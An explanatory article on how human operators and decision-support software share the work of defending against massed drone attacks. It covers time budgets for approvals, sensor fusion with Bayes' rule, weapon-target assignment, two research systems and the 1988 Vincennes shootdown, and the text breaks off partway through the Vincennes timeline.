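# Human operators and AI in air defence against drone swarms

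## What the operator decides and how much time there is

Air defence means finding the aircraft, missiles and drones that approach a defended place, working out which are hostile, and stopping those. Cheap drones have made this harder because an attacker can afford to send dozens or hundreds at once. Computers combine the output of radars, cameras, radio receivers and microphones, mark the objects that look dangerous, and propose what to fire at each. In some arrangements, a person makes the final decision on each engagement, meaning the use of a weapon, jammer or interceptor against one target. Making that decision uses up part of the total time available, which depends on how far away the sensors first detect the drones and how fast the drones fly.

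### The steps of an engagement

The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, gives the sequence as detect, identify, decide and engage, with tracking throughout. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives nearly the same sequence and adds that crews usually have only minutes to complete it. For a raid of many drones, it helps to split "decide" into ranking the targets, choosing a weapon and approving its use, and to count tracking and the check on the result as separate steps, for a total of eight.

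Detection comes first, and Pettyjohn and Campbell say it is often the most difficult step. Existing air defence radars suit fast, high-flying jets, but small drones fly lower and more slowly. Receivers that detect a drone's control signal work only if somebody is steering it by radio, so they miss preprogrammed types such as the Iranian-designed Shahed. Ukraine tracks Shaheds partly with microphones on mobile phone towers. Software can separate faint returns from clutter and raise an alarm. People choose where to place the sensors, and in units with few sensors they still watch the sky. Under the Army manual, air guards scan from 20 degrees below the horizon to 20 degrees above it.

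One detection gives a position at one moment. Software combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of where an object is and how it moves, and merges reports from different sensors so that one drone does not appear as three. The calculations are too fast and repetitive for a person to do, so the operator mostly watches for tracks that drop out or jump.

Human judgement starts to matter at identification. The Army distinguishes two methods. Procedural identification uses rules about who may fly where, at what height and when, while positive identification uses the object's shape on camera, its emissions, or its reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Both have gaps with drones, since many friendly drones carry no transponder to answer the query and the two sides may fly the same commercial model. Software can compare a track's speed, height and image with a library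 of known types, and Pettyjohn and Campbell single out identification as a step that AI could speed up. The operator can look at the camera picture, consult the airspace plan, or call a neighbouring unit to ask whether the object is theirs, which is slow but may settle the matter.

The next step is target ranking, which orders the tracks by how urgently each needs engaging. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a typical decision aid, which produces priority scores or a ranked list for the operator to approve or change. Such a list also reflects decisions commanders made before the raid about which command posts or depots matter most.

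The choice of weapon for each target depends partly on physics and cost. A high-energy laser must hold its beam on one drone at a time, whereas a high-power microwave weapon can disable many at once, but only within a few kilometres and at some risk to friendly electronics. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the cost of a guided rocket at under $20,000 and that of a short-range missile at $450,000 to $1 million. Software can quickly search the possible pairings of weapons and targets, but a person may have information that the software lacks, for instance that the wreckage would fall on a barracks.

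Approval covers both whether to engage and by what means, which the Army manual treats as separate decisions. Whoever gives it needs engagement authority, the right to order or approve an engagement. The weapon then carries out most of the engagement itself, although with some interceptors an operator can still break off the attack. Sensors keep tracking the target in case the shot missed, and a surviving drone goes back into the queue, where the same person must approve a second engagement.

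### In the loop and on the loop

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) is about controlling friendly swarms, but its definitions of human control also apply well to air defence. A function has a human in the loop if it cannot proceed without a person's decision, and a human on the loop if it can proceed by itself while a person supervises and can change what it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on US policy describes human-on-the-loop weapons as those whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement. If the operator is busy elsewhere, only a weapon with a human on the loop will fire.

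"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe individual functions, so both can apply to the same system. A battery might build and rank its tracks automatically while a human supervises (on the loop), but launch missiles only after a human approves (in the loop).

On-the-loop supervision can also happen before, during or after an engagement. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, following earlier work by Baum and Laux, distinguish watching in real time, reviewing afterwards, which can only affect later engagements, and setting limits in advance on what the system may do. For example, a commander may permit automatic fire only inside a certain zone, between certain hours, and at objects below a certain speed. Setting such limits in advance takes no time during the raid, but the commander authorises fire without having seen the particular object that the weapon destroys.

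### Swarms and massed attacks

News reports call almost any large drone attack a swarm. Strictly, a drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, while a massed attack is many drones at once, coordinated or not. The distinction matters to the defender because a swarm can time its arrival and has an internal structure that complicates ranking the attackers. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) proposes software that infers which attackers are interacting and prioritises them partly on that basis. In an uncoordinated raid, the operator can judge each drone more or less on its own.

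Attacks in both current wars have mostly been massed. In Ukraine, the average Russian wave grew from about 100 munitions in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, according to *The New Salvo War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Yet Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, said in July 2026 that Russia had not achieved swarming, as Rozouvan reports in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*. His demanding definition requires AI software that coordinates the drones' strike with no operator involved. Russian forces launch hundreds together, he said, but after 200 kilometres of flight the drones do not arrive together, "and this gives us time to react." Some of the munitions do carry radios that link them into a network, so the distinction between a massed attack and a swarm is not perfectly clear.

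Iran's attacks on the Gulf states look similar from the defender's side. Military Times (2026) describes "drone swarm tactics" and compares them to the saturation seen in Ukraine. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes Shaheds sent in large waves, and counts 1,422 drones that the United Arab Emirates detected between 1 and 8 March 2026. Spread evenly, that would be one drone every eight minutes across the whole country, which a single alert operator could handle. Saturation, when targets arrive faster than the defence can deal with them, depends far more on how closely the drones are bunched than on how many there are.

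### A time budget

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real system. A radar detects 20 drones flying abreast, 5 kilometres away. At 50 metres per second (180 kilometres an hour), they will arrive in 100 seconds. An interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, so any approval after second 80 is too late. If each approval takes 8 seconds, one operator can approve interceptors for 10 drones in that time, and the other 10 drones will arrive untouched.

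In general, the number of approvals the operator can make is (R/v − f)/a, rounded down, where R is the detection distance, v the drones' speed, f the interceptor's flight time and a the time per approval. The example favours the defence because it assumes that tracking and identification take no time, that interceptors are plentiful and never miss, and that a drone can safely be stopped directly over the site. If drones must be stopped at least 500 metres away, the operator loses 10 seconds and can approve only 8 interceptions. If the drones fly twice as fast, the operator can approve only 3. To approve all twenty in the original example, the operator would need either to make each decision in 4 seconds or to have a radar that can detect the drones 9 kilometres away.

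The same formula shows how much an attacker gains by having the drones arrive together. Suppose the twenty drones fly in a column, so that the last crosses the detection line 80 seconds after the first. The operator then has until second 160 to give the last useful approval, which is enough time for one person to approve all twenty engagements. That column is only 4 kilometres long, and Pavlenko's drones could easily be more spread out than that after flying 200 kilometres.

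*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* reaches a related result for an automated defence. It bounds the expected time to defeat an attack by adding the detection delay to the time needed to work through the attackers, which depends on how many the defence can engage at once and how often each attempt succeeds. An operator who approves one target at a time reduces the number engaged at once to one, however many launchers are available. A second person with engagement authority would double that number, and all twenty drones in the example would get an individual decision. The Army manual allows commanders to delegate this authority to lower levels for a quicker response, but warns that they must weigh this against the risk of fratricide, a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces.

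Another remedy is for the operator to approve targets in groups. The software could sort the twenty drones into four groups of five, and the operator could take 16 seconds over each group, twice as long as over a single drone. All twenty would be engaged by second 64. This can still count as having a human in the loop, because the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) covers "specific target groups" as well as individual targets, provided that an operator has selected them. But it saves time only because the operator doesn't examine each drone. An operator who gave every drone the full 8 seconds would need 40 seconds per group and would finish only two groups, the same 10 drones as before. With group approval, the operator no longer judges whether each object belongs with the others, so a friendly drone that the software has put in the wrong group is shot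 down with the rest.

Under a veto arrangement, with the human on the loop, the system prepares to engage all twenty and carries out each launch at second 80 unless the operator has cancelled it. The operator still needs 8 seconds per look and so examines 10, but the weapons now engage the other 10 without anyone having considered them. If the operator can also call off an interceptor in flight, there are 100 seconds in which to examine targets, enough for 12.

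| Arrangement | Operator's time during the raid | Drones engaged | Drones a person examined singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each drone | 80 s | 10 | 10 |
| Approval of four groups | 64 s | 20 | 0 |
| Veto before launch, none used | 80 s | 20 | 10 |
| Limits set beforehand | 0 s | 20 | 0 |

How much the veto protects then depends largely on which 10 tracks the operator looks at. If the software puts low-confidence tracks first, the veto protects more than the raw count suggests. It protects least against wrong classifications made with high confidence, because those tracks go to the back of the queue.

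### Waiting for a better look

The example so far assumes that the operator starts deciding when the drones are 5 kilometres away. In practice, the operator may have little more than a radar return at that distance, and the evidence tends to improve as a drone comes closer and a camera can make out its shape. An operator facing a single drone could watch it for 72 seconds, begin the 8-second decision when it was 1.4 kilometres away, and still be in time. With twenty drones, waiting reduces the number of decisions the operator can make. If the camera is no use beyond 3 kilometres and the operator waits for it, 40 seconds remain, which is enough for 5 approvals instead of 10.

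Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of delayed authorisation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*. A single intruder flew in from the sea at 6 metres per second towards a small stretch of defended coast. Radar and a radio receiver had to agree before the system formed a candidate target, a camera had to confirm it, and a supervisor then had to authorise the response. The supervisor was a program with a set delay, so the experiment did not test how people deliberate. The response went ahead in all 20 runs at each setting when authorisation came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but in none of the 20 runs when it came after 20 seconds.

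The cut-off for approval depended on how long the evidence stayed valid. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation remained valid for 10, so the approval had to arrive within roughly 18.5 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues point out that a longer validity period would give the supervisor more time but raise the risk of acting on stale data. They recommend basing it on the expected decision time as well as on how often the sensors report. The acceptable age of the data also depends on the intruder's speed. Their intruder moved 60 metres in 10 seconds, while a drone flying at 50 metres per second would move 500 metres in that time.

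The same simulation shows that waiting does not always give the operator a better view. When the intruder approached from the rear or the far east, radar and radio detected it in every run, but it never entered the camera's fixed field of view, and the system never confirmed it. An operator who waited for visual confirmation in those cases would still have been waiting when the drone arrived.

### Firing on an uncertain track

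At some point somebody has to act on incomplete evidence, and there are two ways to be wrong. A miss is a threat that the defence treats as harmless or does not see. A false alarm is a harmless or friendly object that it treats as a threat. Let p be the probability that a track is a threat, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The standard rule is to engage when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M).

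If shooting the object by mistake and letting a drone through are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If shooting by mistake would be nine times as bad, for example because the object might be a crewed aircraft and, if it is a drone, is heading for an empty warehouse, the threshold is 0.9. If letting a drone through would be four times as bad as shooting by mistake, the threshold is 0.2.

All of these numbers change during a raid. A defence that holds fire on a distant drone may get another chance to stop it. If q is the probability that it will not, the expected harm from holding fire is roughly q × M, and the threshold for firing becomes F / (F + qM). If F and M are equal and q is 0.1, the defence should be 91 per cent sure before it fires. When q reaches 1, anything above 50 per cent is enough. With a single drone, q stays low until the last seconds, but it is high from the start for an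 operator with twenty tracks, who may never get back to one that was passed over.

Limited ammunition, by contrast, raises the threshold for firing. Every shot, right or wrong, uses an interceptor that may be needed later for a more certain target. If c is the value of that interceptor, the condition becomes p > (F + c) / (F + M), and c rises as the magazine empties. According to CSIS, part of the purpose of Iran's campaign is to make defenders use up costly interceptors on cheap drones.

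The probability that a track is hostile also depends on how many other tracks are hostile, even when the sensor reading is identical. Suppose a radar signature is four times as likely to come from a hostile drone as from a friendly aircraft. On a quiet day, when 1 track in 10 is hostile, p is about 0.31. In the middle of a raid, when 8 in 10 are hostile, the same signature gives 0.94. With the threshold at 0.9, the defence holds fire in the first case and shoots in the second. The reasoning is sound, but about 6 in every 100 tracks with that signature during the raid are friendly, and the defence would shoot at those too, even if one is a pilot flying home.

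The rule can also be used to compare the veto with individual approval. Suppose that one of the twenty tracks is a friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled, that the operator would recognise it given 8 seconds, and that the order of inspection is random. With individual approval, the aircraft is safe, but on average 9.5 hostile drones get through. With the veto, no hostile drone gets through, but the aircraft has an even chance of being among the 10 tracks that nobody examines, and so of being shot down. The veto is the better choice only if losing the aircraft is less than 19 times as bad as letting one drone through, which is probably true for a small friendly drone but not for a crewed jet.

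Armies set the threshold by order, in coarse steps, rather than giving operators this formula. The US Army calls the setting the weapons control status. Under "weapons free", a unit may engage any drone it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only drones it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. A unit may therefore engage an unidentified track under "weapons free" but not, on the same evidence, under "weapons tight". Under the manual, a headquarters can set the status separately for different weapons, kinds of aircraft and volumes of airspace, so a unit can be under "weapons free" for small drones and "weapons tight" for anything that might have a pilot.

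## Software that fuses sensor data and ranks targets: two research systems

A firing threshold is useful only with an estimate of how likely a track is to be hostile. Sensor fusion supplies that estimate by combining radar, radio, camera and sound data into one set of tracks and identities. Other software then works out which weapon should engage which target. Both calculations can be done by hand for small cases, and both depend on numbers that people choose before the raid begins.

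### What each sensor detects and misses

*Intelligent Counter-UAV Threat Detection Using Hierarchical Fuzzy Decision-Making and Sensor Fusion* (Arapoglou, Zacharia and Papoutsidakis, 2025) describes radar as the most established drone sensor. Radar has a long range, works in the dark and in bad weather, and tracks an object's movement. Spinning propellers alter the echo in a way that helps software tell a drone from a bird. But small drones return a weak echo, and buildings can block the beam from reaching low-flying drones.

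Radio receivers pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, and can locate both. According to *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on sensing drones through mobile phone networks, an active link is the easiest thing to detect and already reveals a lot about the drone's mission. Unlike these receivers, radar also detects drones that transmit nothing. The receiver's software compares each signal with a library of known types, which somebody has to keep up to date, and crowded Wi-Fi bands cause false alarms. The US Department of Defense's short guide *Counter-UAS Operations* (2026) notes that control over mobile phone networks and fibre-optic cable is becoming more common.

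Microphones work without a radio link or light. Arapoglou and colleagues put the range of microphones at about 300 metres in good conditions, which a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers in 6 seconds. Wind shortens the range. In *Outdoor Microphone Range Tests and Spectral Analysis of UAV Acoustic Signatures*, Jekateryńczuk and Piotrowski (2025) played a tone about as loud as a small drone to several microphones outdoors. They found that in strong wind a windshield lengthened one model's range by 31 to 131 per cent, depending on direction. City noise is also a problem. The acoustic part of *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a research system that fuses several kinds of sensor, reached 81.2 per cent accuracy in urban conditions, with a false-alarm rate of 14.7 per cent.

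Cameras identify objects well but are poor at finding them. Fog and cloud obscure the picture, and a camera zoomed in far enough to identify a small drone covers very little sky. The FAA's *Attachment 3 UAS Detection Technical Considerations*, a 2019 document from the US aviation regulator, treats radar and radio as the primary means of detection, and cameras and microphones mainly as ways to validate detections. Ukraine's microphones on phone towers are an exception, presumably because a large network makes up for each microphone's short range.

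Independent measurements of these sensors' performance are scarce, and many of the quoted ranges come from manufacturers. The US DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025) gives some results from government tests without naming the products. One short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65 per cent of flights. With a clear line of sight, it had a position for the drone 54 per cent of the time, and the median wait for a first position was 31 seconds. In another test, a radio receiver located the drone in 73 per cent of flights and a radar in 53 per cent. With a clear line of sight, the receiver's median wait was 3 seconds and the radar's was 122. The tests covered equipment for police and other civilian agencies, and a large military radar may do much better, but a 122-second wait is longer than an entire 100-second raid.

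Two sensors together can do better than either alone, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose the receiver and the radar in the second test fail independently. A system that raises an alarm when either one reports a drone would catch 87 per cent of flights, while one that waits for both would catch 39 per cent. Waiting for both reduces false alarms, however. If each sensor gave a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, the "either" rule would give one 19 per cent of the time and the "both" rule 1 per cent.

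Borghoff and colleagues used the "both" rule in their coastal simulation, and it made the system brittle. When they switched off either the radar or the radio receiver, the software formed no candidate target in any of 20 runs, although the other sensors still worked. Switching off the microphones made no difference, because the rule did not use them.

### Matching reports to tracks

Before software can combine two reports, it has to determine whether they concern the same object. It usually uses a track's last known position and speed to predict where the object should be when the next report arrives. It then draws a region around that prediction, sized to the likely errors, and considers only reports that fall inside. If several reports could match several tracks, it picks the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch, then corrects each track towards its report. It may start a new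 track from a report that fits no existing one, and it deletes a track that receives no reports for long enough.

This works well until objects come close together. In the DHS tests, the radars' average position error was about 15 metres. That is no problem when two drones are 200 metres apart, but at 20 metres a report from one may land nearer to the predicted position of the other, and the software may swap them. Swapping two hostile drones does little harm, but swapping a hostile drone with a friendly one puts each label on the wrong aircraft, and any approval to engage the hostile drone then applies to the friendly one.

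Sensors also differ in what they report. A single radio receiver may give only a bearing, so any track along that line is a possible match. Comparing arrival times helps, but isn't always enough. Borghoff and colleagues paired radar and radio reports that arrived within 3 seconds of each other, and the system still completed its task every time when they varied that window from half a second to 4 seconds. But their scenario contained only one intruder. With twenty drones transmitting at once, twenty radio reports could arrive within the window for a single radar report, and the software would need position as well as time to match them.

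*Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) distinguishes between merging raw data, features extracted from each sensor's data, and each sensor's decision. Merging decisions loses some detail, but it is the easiest method for an operator to check because each sensor's decision remains available. It is also the easiest to work through by hand.

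### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability that a track is hostile before anyone considers the sensor reports. Expressed as odds, the calculation is a multiplication:

odds after the reports = prior odds × L₁ × L₂

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that sensor's report if the object is hostile divided by the probability of the same report if the object is friendly.

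Suppose a radar report is 4 times as likely for a hostile target as for a non-hostile one, a camera report is 5 times as likely, and the two sensors err independently. Together, the reports multiply the odds that the target is hostile by 20. On a quiet day, the prior probability that it is hostile might be 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. The reports raise the odds to 20 to 19, or a probability of 51 per cent. During a raid, the prior might be 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, and the same reports raise the odds to 180 to 1, or a probability of over 99 per cent.

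A high prior can also outweigh contrary evidence. If the only sensor report on an object in the same raid favours "friendly" by 4 to 1, the odds that it is hostile fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1. That is still a 69 per cent probability, so a defence with its threshold at 0.5 would fire. A second, independent report of equal strength would lower the probability to 36 per cent. A transponder reply that was a hundred times more likely to come from a friendly aircraft than from a hostile one would lower it to 8 per cent without either report.

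The figure of 69 per cent is right if the prior is right. But a prior of 90 per cent describes the average track in the raid, and it may be badly wrong for a particular part of the sky, such as the corridor that friendly jets use to return to base. Somebody has to choose the prior, either directly or by choosing the data from which the software estimates it. An operator who sees only "69 per cent hostile" cannot tell that the sensor reading suggested "friendly" and that the track was rated as probably hostile only because of an assumption about the raid.

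The likelihood ratios have to come from tests. As a rough example, if the 81.2 per cent accuracy of the urban microphones in *DroneShield-AI* were also the share of drones they detect, an alarm would be about 5.5 times (0.812/0.147) as likely with a drone present as without one. This ratio applies only to whether a drone is present. If both sides fly the same commercial model, the sound is equally likely from either, so the ratio for "hostile" against "friendly" is 1 and the odds do not change. Radar, microphone and camera may all detect a drone without providing any evidence about whose it is.

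### When sensors share their mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, given what the object really is, one sensor's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Otherwise the second ratio has to take account of the first report:

L₂ = P(second report | hostile, first report) / P(second report | friendly, first report)

Suppose the camera software labels 80 per cent of hostile drones "hostile", and also 16 per cent of friendly ones, which gives the 5 to 1 ratio used above. Suppose too that its developers trained it on the same catalogue of drone types as the radar software, so both tend to mislabel the same friendly drones. The camera software might then mislabel 64 per cent of the friendly drones that the radar software has already mislabelled. If the figure for hostile drones stays at 80 per cent, the camera's agreement multiplies the odds that a drone is hostile by only 80/64, or 1.25,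 and the two reports together multiply them by 5. On the quiet day, the correct probability is then 21 per cent, but software that assumes the reports are independent still gives 51 per cent.

A single sensor can produce the same error by repeating itself. If an object's shape gives a misleading echo once, it will probably give another a fraction of a second later. Software that starts from the 5 per cent prior and treats five such echoes as separate evidence, each at 4 to 1, arrives at 98 per cent. If the later echoes add nothing new, the correct figure is 17 per cent. A similar error can occur in a network when a battery sends its identification to a neighbour, the neighbour's software sends it back as its own, and the first battery counts one guess twice.

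Sensors can also depend on each other for detection. In one of the DHS tests, a radar detected the drone in 60 per cent of opportunities and a camera in 51 per cent, and the camera could turn automatically to wherever the radar directed it. Two independent sensors with those rates would together detect the drone in 80 per cent of opportunities. If this camera only looked where the radar had already found something, the pair would detect no more than the radar alone, though the camera would still be useful because it would give the operator a picture to look at.

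Arapoglou and colleagues account for overlap when they rate which pairs of sensors are worth combining. They estimate it by comparing the sensors' capabilities in the published literature. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicating coverage, but two sensors with very different capabilities can still share a faulty catalogue, and a calculation using Bayes' rule must account for the errors they share.

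As an extreme case, Borghoff and colleagues deliberately deceived their system with forged radar, radio and camera observations of an object that did not exist. Because the forgeries agreed with one another, the software confirmed a threat in all 20 runs. The response went ahead in the 10 runs in which the simulated supervisor authorised it, and the supervisor's refusal stopped it in the other 10. A person might not have known to refuse, however, because the screen would have shown three sensors in agreement.

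### Which interceptor for which drone

Once the tracks have identities, software can propose how to share out the weapons. The standard way to state this problem, called weapon-target assignment, is to minimise

expected loss = Σ (value of what the target threatens × probability that the target survives)

where the sum runs over all targets. If each interceptor succeeds with probability p and n of them go after the same target, independently, that target survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

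In a simple example, a defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and faces two drones. The first drone threatens an asset worth 10, and the second threatens one worth either 4 or 1.

| Values of the two assets | One interceptor at each drone | Both at the first drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.2 | 0.9 + 4.0 = 4.9 |
| 10 and 1 | 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3 | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 |

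When the first asset is worth 10, sending the second interceptor after the first drone reduces the expected loss by 2.1. Sending it after the second drone reduces the loss by 0.7 times the second asset's value, which is better if that asset is worth more than 3. The defence should therefore spread its shots if the values are 10 and 4, but send both interceptors after the first drone if they are 10 and 1.

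A person sets these values, and no sensor reading can show whether a warehouse should count as 4 or 2. That choice determines whether anything is fired at a drone heading for the warehouse. An operator who approves the software's plan also accepts the values, but may not have helped choose them or even seen them.

The table also rests on the assumption that both interceptors launch at the same time. The defence does better if it has time to fire one and see the result before deciding where to send the other. It fires first at the drone that threatens the more valuable asset. If that shot hits, the second interceptor goes after the other drone, and if it misses, the second goes after the same drone. With asset values of 10 and 4, the expected loss falls from 4.2 to 2.9. Firing in sequence takes longer, however. With a flight time of 20 seconds and 8 seconds for each approval, the second interceptor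 reaches its target at second 56. That is well within a 100-second raid, but an operator with twenty drones to deal with could seldom wait that long.

Uncertain identity complicates the ranking. Suppose track A is 51 per cent likely to be hostile and would threaten the asset worth 10, while track B is 99 per cent likely to be hostile and would threaten the asset worth 4. Multiplying value by probability gives 5.1 for A and 4.0 for B, so A comes first. But this leaves out the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft. If that harm counts as 5, stopping A is worth 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 5, or 2.65, and stopping B is worth 3.91, so B comes first. Somebody has to supply the figure for this harm, and software that lacks one in effect uses zero.

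A person can check every way of assigning two interceptors to two drones. With ten interceptors and twenty drones, there are about 10 trillion possible allocations if every interceptor is used. Research therefore concentrates on finding good allocations quickly, and two recent systems do this in different ways.

### A ranker trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, by Alessandro Palmas of the company Artificial Twin, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts towards actions that earn more. In this simulation, 50 explosive drones enter one side of an area 200 metres square and head for three protected zones, which Palmas valued at 2, 5 and 10. Four fixed weapons defend the zones. Each weapon takes time to turn towards a new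 target and needs half a second to recharge after firing. At each decision step, the program picks one drone for each weapon.

Whenever a drone hits a zone, the program loses points equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. It therefore learns to minimise much the same loss as the weapon-target formula, without being given rules for doing so. Palmas trained it for 80 million steps, then tested it on 500 new attacks and compared it with a hand-written rule and with random choice.

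Random choice did worst. Under the hand-written rule, the zones suffered 52.1 per cent of the damage they would have taken if every drone had got through. The trained program cut this to 40.7 per cent, about a fifth less. It also kept the weapons locked on to targets for 67 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the rule.

That is a real improvement over this rule, but the rule is not a strong baseline. The rule scores each drone by its distance from the zones, the zones' value and size, and the drone's explosive power. It has no term for speed or heading, and the published formula gives all four weapons the same ranking. The trained program receives each drone's recent positions, from which it can infer movement, and the direction each weapon is pointing. Some of the gain may therefore come from better information rather than learning. Palmas mentions other common rules, including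 one that estimates how close each drone is to impact, but did not test them.

The simulated sensors' position errors are typically under a metre, compared with about 15 metres in the DHS radar tests, although those tests covered much longer distances. But the sensors correctly recognise a medium explosive charge only 40 per cent of the time. The attackers follow preset paths and do not react to the defence. There are no decoys or friendly aircraft, so the program never has to decide whether to fire.

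A written formula is also easier to change during a raid than a trained program. A commander who decides that the warehouse matters more than the depot can change one number in the formula. Palmas's program does not take the zones' values as an input. The values were fixed throughout training and shaped what the program learned, so changing them would probably require new training, and the commander would have to choose them well before the attack.

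Although Palmas offers the program as a decision aid, no human operator took part in the experiment. The program controlled the simulated weapons directly, so the 40.7 per cent is the result of full automation. Having an operator approve each engagement would be hard in this scenario. A drone flying straight at 20 metres per second needs only about 6 seconds to get from the starting line to the middle of the nearest zone. An operator who takes 8 seconds over a decision could not approve even one engagement in that time, and the program is choosing targets for four weapons at once. Such a ranking might help an operator at longer distances, but Palmas's results do not measure how much.

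### Allocating defenders under uncertain sensing

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, by Shriya Pandey and Devaprakash Muniraj of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, uses an explicit formula to rank targets and focuses on uncertain sensor data. Six interceptor drones defend a single zone against ten attackers, and the interceptors can fly at least three times as fast as the attackers. In each short time window, the software estimates which attackers the sensors have detected and how uncertain their positions are, scores each attacker's urgency, and sends interceptors after them.

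The urgency score adds up four things: how soon an attacker could reach the zone, how close it is now, how central it appears to be in the attackers' network, and the forecast probability that it will break through. The software then scales the total by its confidence in the track, so a doubtful track counts for less. If a known attacker is no longer detected, the software raises that attacker's forecast risk.

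The method assigns each defender to at most one attacker and each attacker to at most one defender, so it never sends two interceptors at one target, whereas the weapon-target formula sometimes does. There is only one asset, so the method doesn't need values for different assets. People still choose how to weight each part of the score and how to trade urgency against the time an interception would take.

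In 5,000 simulated attacks with perfect sensing, the defenders intercepted 99.9 per cent of the attackers. With uncertain sensing, they intercepted 85.6 per cent. If each of the ten attackers had an independent 85.6 per cent chance of being stopped, the defenders would stop all ten in only about 21 per cent of attacks. In a separate set of 100 runs, with slightly faster defenders, the full method kept every attacker out in only 23 per cent of runs. This second measure is more useful for a site that cannot absorb a hit, such as an ammunition depot, while the 85.6 per cent figure is more useful for a site that can.

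Pandey and Muniraj then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. One replacement was "greedy" assignment, which takes the best available pairing first and then the best of what is left. Suppose defender 1 can reach attacker A in 5 seconds and B in 6, while defender 2 needs 6 seconds for A and 20 for B. A greedy method sends defender 1 after A because that is the shortest time, which leaves defender 2 with a 20-second chase after B. A method that considers all the pairings together sends defender 1 after B and defender 2 after A, so both interceptions take 6 seconds.

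The table gives the percentage of runs in which no attacker got through, under three sets of conditions.

| Version of the method | Standard conditions | Stricter detection threshold | Slower defenders that must get closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23 | 27 | 17 |
| Without the network term | 26 | 29 | 18 |
| Without the breach forecast | 23 | 29 | 17 |
| Timing only | 26 | 27 | 16 |
| Greedy assignment | 7 | 11 | 9 |

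With 100 runs for each entry, most of these figures are uncertain by 7 to 9 points either way. Greedy assignment was clearly worse in the first two columns and probably in the third. None of the other changes made a detectable difference. A method that considered only timing did as well as one that also analysed the attackers' network and forecast their breakthroughs. Under standard conditions, dropping only the forecast cut the average computing time per run from 2.6 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

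So the elaborate ranking contributed little in these tests, while choosing the pairings jointly and the quality of the sensing both mattered a great deal. The network analysis may have contributed little because there were few links between attackers to analyse. In one run that Pandey and Muniraj show in detail, the attackers flew erratic or roundabout paths and the defenders stopped all ten, but the software inferred no links between attackers. The network term might contribute more against a more tightly coordinated swarm.

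Pandey and Muniraj compared their method only with variants of itself, so how it compares with other published methods is unknown. In their tests, as in Palmas's simulation, every object in the air apart from the defenders was hostile. Neither system has been tested on the object that is rated 69 per cent hostile although its only sensor report points to "friendly".

Pandey and Muniraj did not test a human operator either, and their method would be awkward to combine with an operator's approval of each assignment. The software keeps revising which defender is assigned to which attacker as the attack develops, with a waiting period to stop defenders from switching back and forth. Every revision would need a new decision, and the software might replace an assignment while the operator was still considering it. At 8 seconds per approval, one round of assignments for six defenders would take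 48 seconds to approve. In the simulated attacks with uncertain sensing, the attackers that broke through did so after 10.5 seconds on average.

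## Two older automated defences: Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Unlike the two research systems, Aegis and Patriot have been used by human operators in war to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for air defence at sea, and Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets. Neither case involved drones or large numbers of incoming aircraft, so saturation does not explain the shootdowns.

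### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and climbed towards the ship. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

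| Local time | Aegis data on the aircraft | Events in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 km away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 63 km, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 54 km, 7,000 feet | The air defence officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
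| 10:22 | 37 km, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 28 km, 11,000 feet | A crew member starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 19 km, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

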